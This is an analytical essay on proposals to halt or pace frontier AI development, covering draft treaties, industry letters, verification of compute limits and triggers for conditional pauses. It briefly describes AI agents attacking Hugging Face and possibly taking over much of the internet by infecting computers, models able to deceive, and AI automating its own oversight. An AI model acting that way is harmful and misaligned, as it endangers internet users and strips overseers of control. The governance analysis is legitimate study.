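In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. Soon afterwards, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures.

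The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty the following month that shows what such a ban might involve. The United States and China would lead it, and members would forbid any training run of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and monitor many smaller ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a facility open to monitoring. Members would also restrict research into more efficient training methods. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

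Many people in the industry want something weaker. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports on "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter whose signatories included senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

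Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, did ask for this in September. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that more capable agents with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such agents might be able to take over much of the internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely. His plan has three steps:

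1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

Training would continue under this plan, but companies would have to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would have to confirm that they had. In his second essay, in November, Amodei rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a law instead. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much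 more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal a few hours later. They want to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence, because people might lose control even of a perfectly well-intentioned system if they could not understand it. Altman said the limit could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). OpenAI also wants common standards so that cautious companies do not lose out to faster ones (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*).

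Supporters of a halt were unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 after reading that Anthropic's own waiting period would be only 14 days. He thinks the only safe choice is to stop the car.

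Some arithmetic supports Häggström. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once it is largely building itself. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months. Even these totals overstate the delay, since the company can keep using its previous model for research during each wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the 14-day wait could grow over time.

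### Resilience as an alternative

Other researchers think a halt would target the wrong thing. They regard AI as a normal technology that, like electricity or the internet, will change society a great deal but over decades. A new method becomes useful only after companies turn it into products and people reorganise their work around it. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electric power, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Hospitals and courts adopt AI even more slowly, partly because regulators require evidence that it works.

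On this view, most risks come from how people use AI, so society has time to adjust. Governments should invest in resilience, the strategy Wildavsky recommended. They should patch software, prepare for attacks, monitor how people use AI and fund research that reduces uncertainty. If superintelligence never arrives, drastic measures against it could do real damage, for instance by concentrating the technology in a few companies.

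The argument about slow adoption is strong for harms such as bad medical advice or biased hiring, which can grow only as fast as customers adopt the product. It is weaker for the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out were still in testing and didn't need anyone to adopt them. The normal-technology view also depends on a forecast that AI will remain a tool under human control, which is largely what supporters of a halt dispute.

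However, resilience appeals to people with very different forecasts. The Singapore Consensus is a list of AI research priorities with more than 100 contributors. Its coordinators, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), made resilience one of its four main areas this year because growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They recommend, for example, patching important software faster and having DNA manufacturers screen their orders. Altman said in a podcast, quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), that companies might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities, which would make a slowdown a way to build resilience.

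### Refusals in Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the September proposal. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If the winner takes everything, even a small delay is a serious loss. But the country that wins benefits only if it can control what it has built, and the companies themselves now doubt that it can.

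Romero also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given the newspaper grounds for this charge. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wants tighter limits on chip exports to China. A Chinese official could read this as an offer to freeze the race with America ahead, much as Soviet officials read the Baruch Plan.

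China may still be open to some agreements, despite one newspaper's reaction. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, although he emphasised sharing the technology as much as limiting its risks. Researchers from Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and a Chinese government institute contributed to the Singapore Consensus. In the autumn of 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Like the Cold War hotline, these modest measures require little of either side, and they don't show whether either government would give up a lead.

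### What people say against a halt

The most common objection to a halt, and one Wildavsky would have made, is that it stops learning from use. Amodei thinks this objection was decisive in 2023, when some researchers first proposed a six-month pause. The models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls the current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and believes even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent them on alignment.

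This reasoning weakens the objection to a halt more than Amodei acknowledges. If researchers still have so much to learn from current models, they could study them for years while nobody trained stronger ones. Customers could also keep using current models and finding faults, since a halt to training doesn't require a halt to deployment. The lessons may not carry over to stronger models, but releasing those models to find out would defeat the purpose of the halt.

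Verification is a more serious problem. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its computers are working on. MIRI's treaty would therefore have governments track chips, and its numbers can be checked. An H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need about five years to complete 10^24 operations. A hidden group that small would be nearly useless. But 1,000 of them would need only a month and would fit in an ordinary warehouse. Inspectors would have to find such warehouses in countries where smugglers already trade in chips.

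Better training methods would also let a developer do more each year with 10^24 operations. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research into them, but that part of the treaty is the hardest to enforce because a new method may exist only in a few people's heads. But verification doesn't have to be perfect. A government that hides a small project for a year gains less than one that openly builds the world's largest data centres, and the risk of getting caught deters some cheating. The test moratorium suggests that governments could also use a temporary halt to find out how well they can detect violations.

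Another problem with a halt is that rivals would keep going. Axios describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by racing although all would prefer a slower pace. Whether this is true depends on how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose that each of two companies values slowing down together at 3, racing together at 1, and slowing down alone at 0. If racing alone is worth 4, each company will race whatever the other does, and only an outside authority can change that. If the danger reduces that value to 2, each company would rather slow down, provided it trusts the other to do the same.

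Outside evaluators can supply that trust, so they are most useful in the second case, while the argument for binding law is strongest in the first. The same reasoning applies to governments, except that they have no authority above them. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei should state whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included everyone who matters. If he would, his objection to a pause is about China and verification. If he would not, he thinks the benefits of AI outweigh the risk, and more reliable inspections would not change his mind.

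Progress may also jump when a halt ends. Suppose the computing power used in the largest training run would otherwise quadruple every year. If chip factories kept working through a two-year halt, a developer could increase its computing power 16-fold in a single step afterwards. Without the halt, it might have reached the same level through six generations of models, each using about 1.6 times as much computing power as the last. A badly designed halt would therefore remove one of the main safeguards in gradual deployment, the resemblance between one model and the next. Lifting the limit in small steps, or limiting chip production as well, would prevent this. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests had no comparable safeguards, and the Soviet Union followed it with its largest series of tests up to that time.

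Finally, a halt may never end. The Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions for lifting its ban, but nobody has defined how to measure scientific consensus or public support, and a few prominent dissenters might be enough to keep the ban in place. Delay would harm people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban, presumably because they doubt that anyone could ever control such a system. Unless they are right, people would go without its benefits indefinitely for no good reason. But a halt may be more likely to end too early. With so much money and military advantage at stake, governments could easily lift it before researchers had solved the problem it was meant to give them time for.

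### What adaptation may be unable to fix

Adaptation depends on being able to change course after something goes wrong, but developers cannot recall a model's weights once they are published. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones. People may therefore be able to download a model as capable as today's best private ones within a year.

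Stopping also gets harder with every year of use, as Collingridge would have predicted. This is happening inside AI companies as well as among their customers. Bengio and colleagues report that developers now use AI to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight, so people may struggle to check the AI that does this work. Such a company might no longer be able to investigate a faulty model without relying on a closely related one.

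The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large expert panel chaired by Bengio, found that evidence on how well resilience measures work was still limited. This is partly because many of the measures are new, and partly because their real test is a severe attack, which has been rare.

Software security shows how hard it can be to keep up with AI. Bengio and colleagues say that new models increased the number of weaknesses found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, or more than elevenfold. Finding more weaknesses helps if the software's owners repair them before attackers use them. But a team that could repair 100 a month and used to receive 80 would now receive at least 880, so its backlog would grow by at least 780 a month unless AI also sped up repairs. Slower development would help such teams catch up only if they used the time to increase the number of repairs they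 could make each month.

Adaptation is still useful, because most harms from AI are still limited and institutions do better when they learn from them. But adaptation can replace a halt only if someone can correct the worst failure in time. Where that is doubtful, the rules need to include a power to order a halt.

### A halt that begins when a trigger is met

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from GovAI, describes how a conditional halt could work. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers are told so that they can pause related work too. Everyone studies the problem, and work resumes only once agreed safety thresholds are met. The proposal sets out four versions, in which pauses are voluntary, agreed among developers, ordered by a shared auditor, or required by law.

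The main proposals leave different parts of this system undefined.

| Proposal | What triggers the halt | Who judges | Who must obey | When work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Any attempt to build superintelligence | Not specified | Everyone | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Amodei's proposed law | Capability thresholds, with no values yet | A qualified agency | Frontier companies | When safety catches up with capability |
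| OpenAI's limit | AI exceeding human intelligence by a set amount | Not specified | Not specified | As confidence in safety grows |
| *Coordinated Pausing*, auditor version | Any participant's model fails a set of tests | A single auditor | Developers who agree to take part | When safety thresholds are met |

**A measurable condition.** OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options, so lower is better. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses much of what a model gains by reasoning step by step. A model could therefore become far more dangerous without crossing a perplexity limit.

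Tests for particular dangers are more relevant, but they will produce false alarms. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. It will flag 4.5% of all models correctly and 9.5% wrongly, so about two halts in three will be mistakes. Developers would soon lose patience if each mistake delayed them by a year. A better design would start with an automatic pause of a few weeks while investigators looked for independent evidence, and extend it only if they found some. American missile warning officers used a similar arrangement around 1980, in which alarms had to pass through several stages before they reached the president.

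Amodei points out that bank supervisors already work inside some banks alongside the staff. His proposed independent evaluators would have similar access to AI companies, which matters because most of the serious failures of 2026 happened where customers could not see them. But Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not delivered the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that reports and audits will have much effect unless bad results have consequences, since a company can satisfy the letter of almost any reporting rule.

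Evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may also come to share their outlook. INPO's inspectors softened their reports when chief executives objected, even though INPO had the industry's backing. An agency could reduce the pressure by paying the evaluators itself and moving them between companies. But they would still need to report to someone who could order a halt, and the American companies' evaluators have no such person to report to.

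**Authority over all the leading developers.** A halt that misses some developers is worth less, and the earlier model of warning and response gives a rough idea of how much. In its dangerous case, the chance of being warned first and fixing the problem in time was 0.21 if nobody stopped after the warning and 0.56 if everybody did. The chance is about 0.34 if the halt removes half of the danger and about 0.51 if it removes nine-tenths. A partial halt can therefore be well worth having, at least if the developers outside it do not speed up in response.

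Rival companies can't safely arrange a halt by themselves, because competition law generally forbids them from agreeing to hold back products. A national law would solve that problem within one country. But open models are only 3 to 12 months behind, so a halt that bound only the leading companies might give them less than a year before others caught up. The followers might slow down too, since they learn much from the leaders, but nobody can count on the one or two years Amodei hopes for unless the halt also covers developers of open models, many of whom are Chinese.

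The scientists at Asilomar had the best rule for restarting. They allowed each kind of recombinant DNA experiment under precautions that matched its risk, without waiting for proof that the technology was safe. Later evidence showed which precautions could be dropped. An AI regulator could likewise let developers train a slightly larger model with no internet access, then let employees use it if monitoring worked, and customers some time after that. This would also prevent the sudden jump that critics of a halt expect.

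A rule for resuming work after a halt has to settle who carries the burden of proof. If work resumes unless the regulator objects within 90 days, an understaffed regulator will approve models by default without understanding them. If work resumes only when the developer has shown that the fault is fixed, the halt could last for years, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a model is safe. A reasonable compromise would require more proof when the possible harm was greater. It would also set a review date by which the regulator had to explain any extension, but the halt would not lapse automatically on that date. Governments and companies would need to agree on the rule before the first halt was triggered, because afterwards the developer of the halted model would have a strong incentive to argue for a weaker one.
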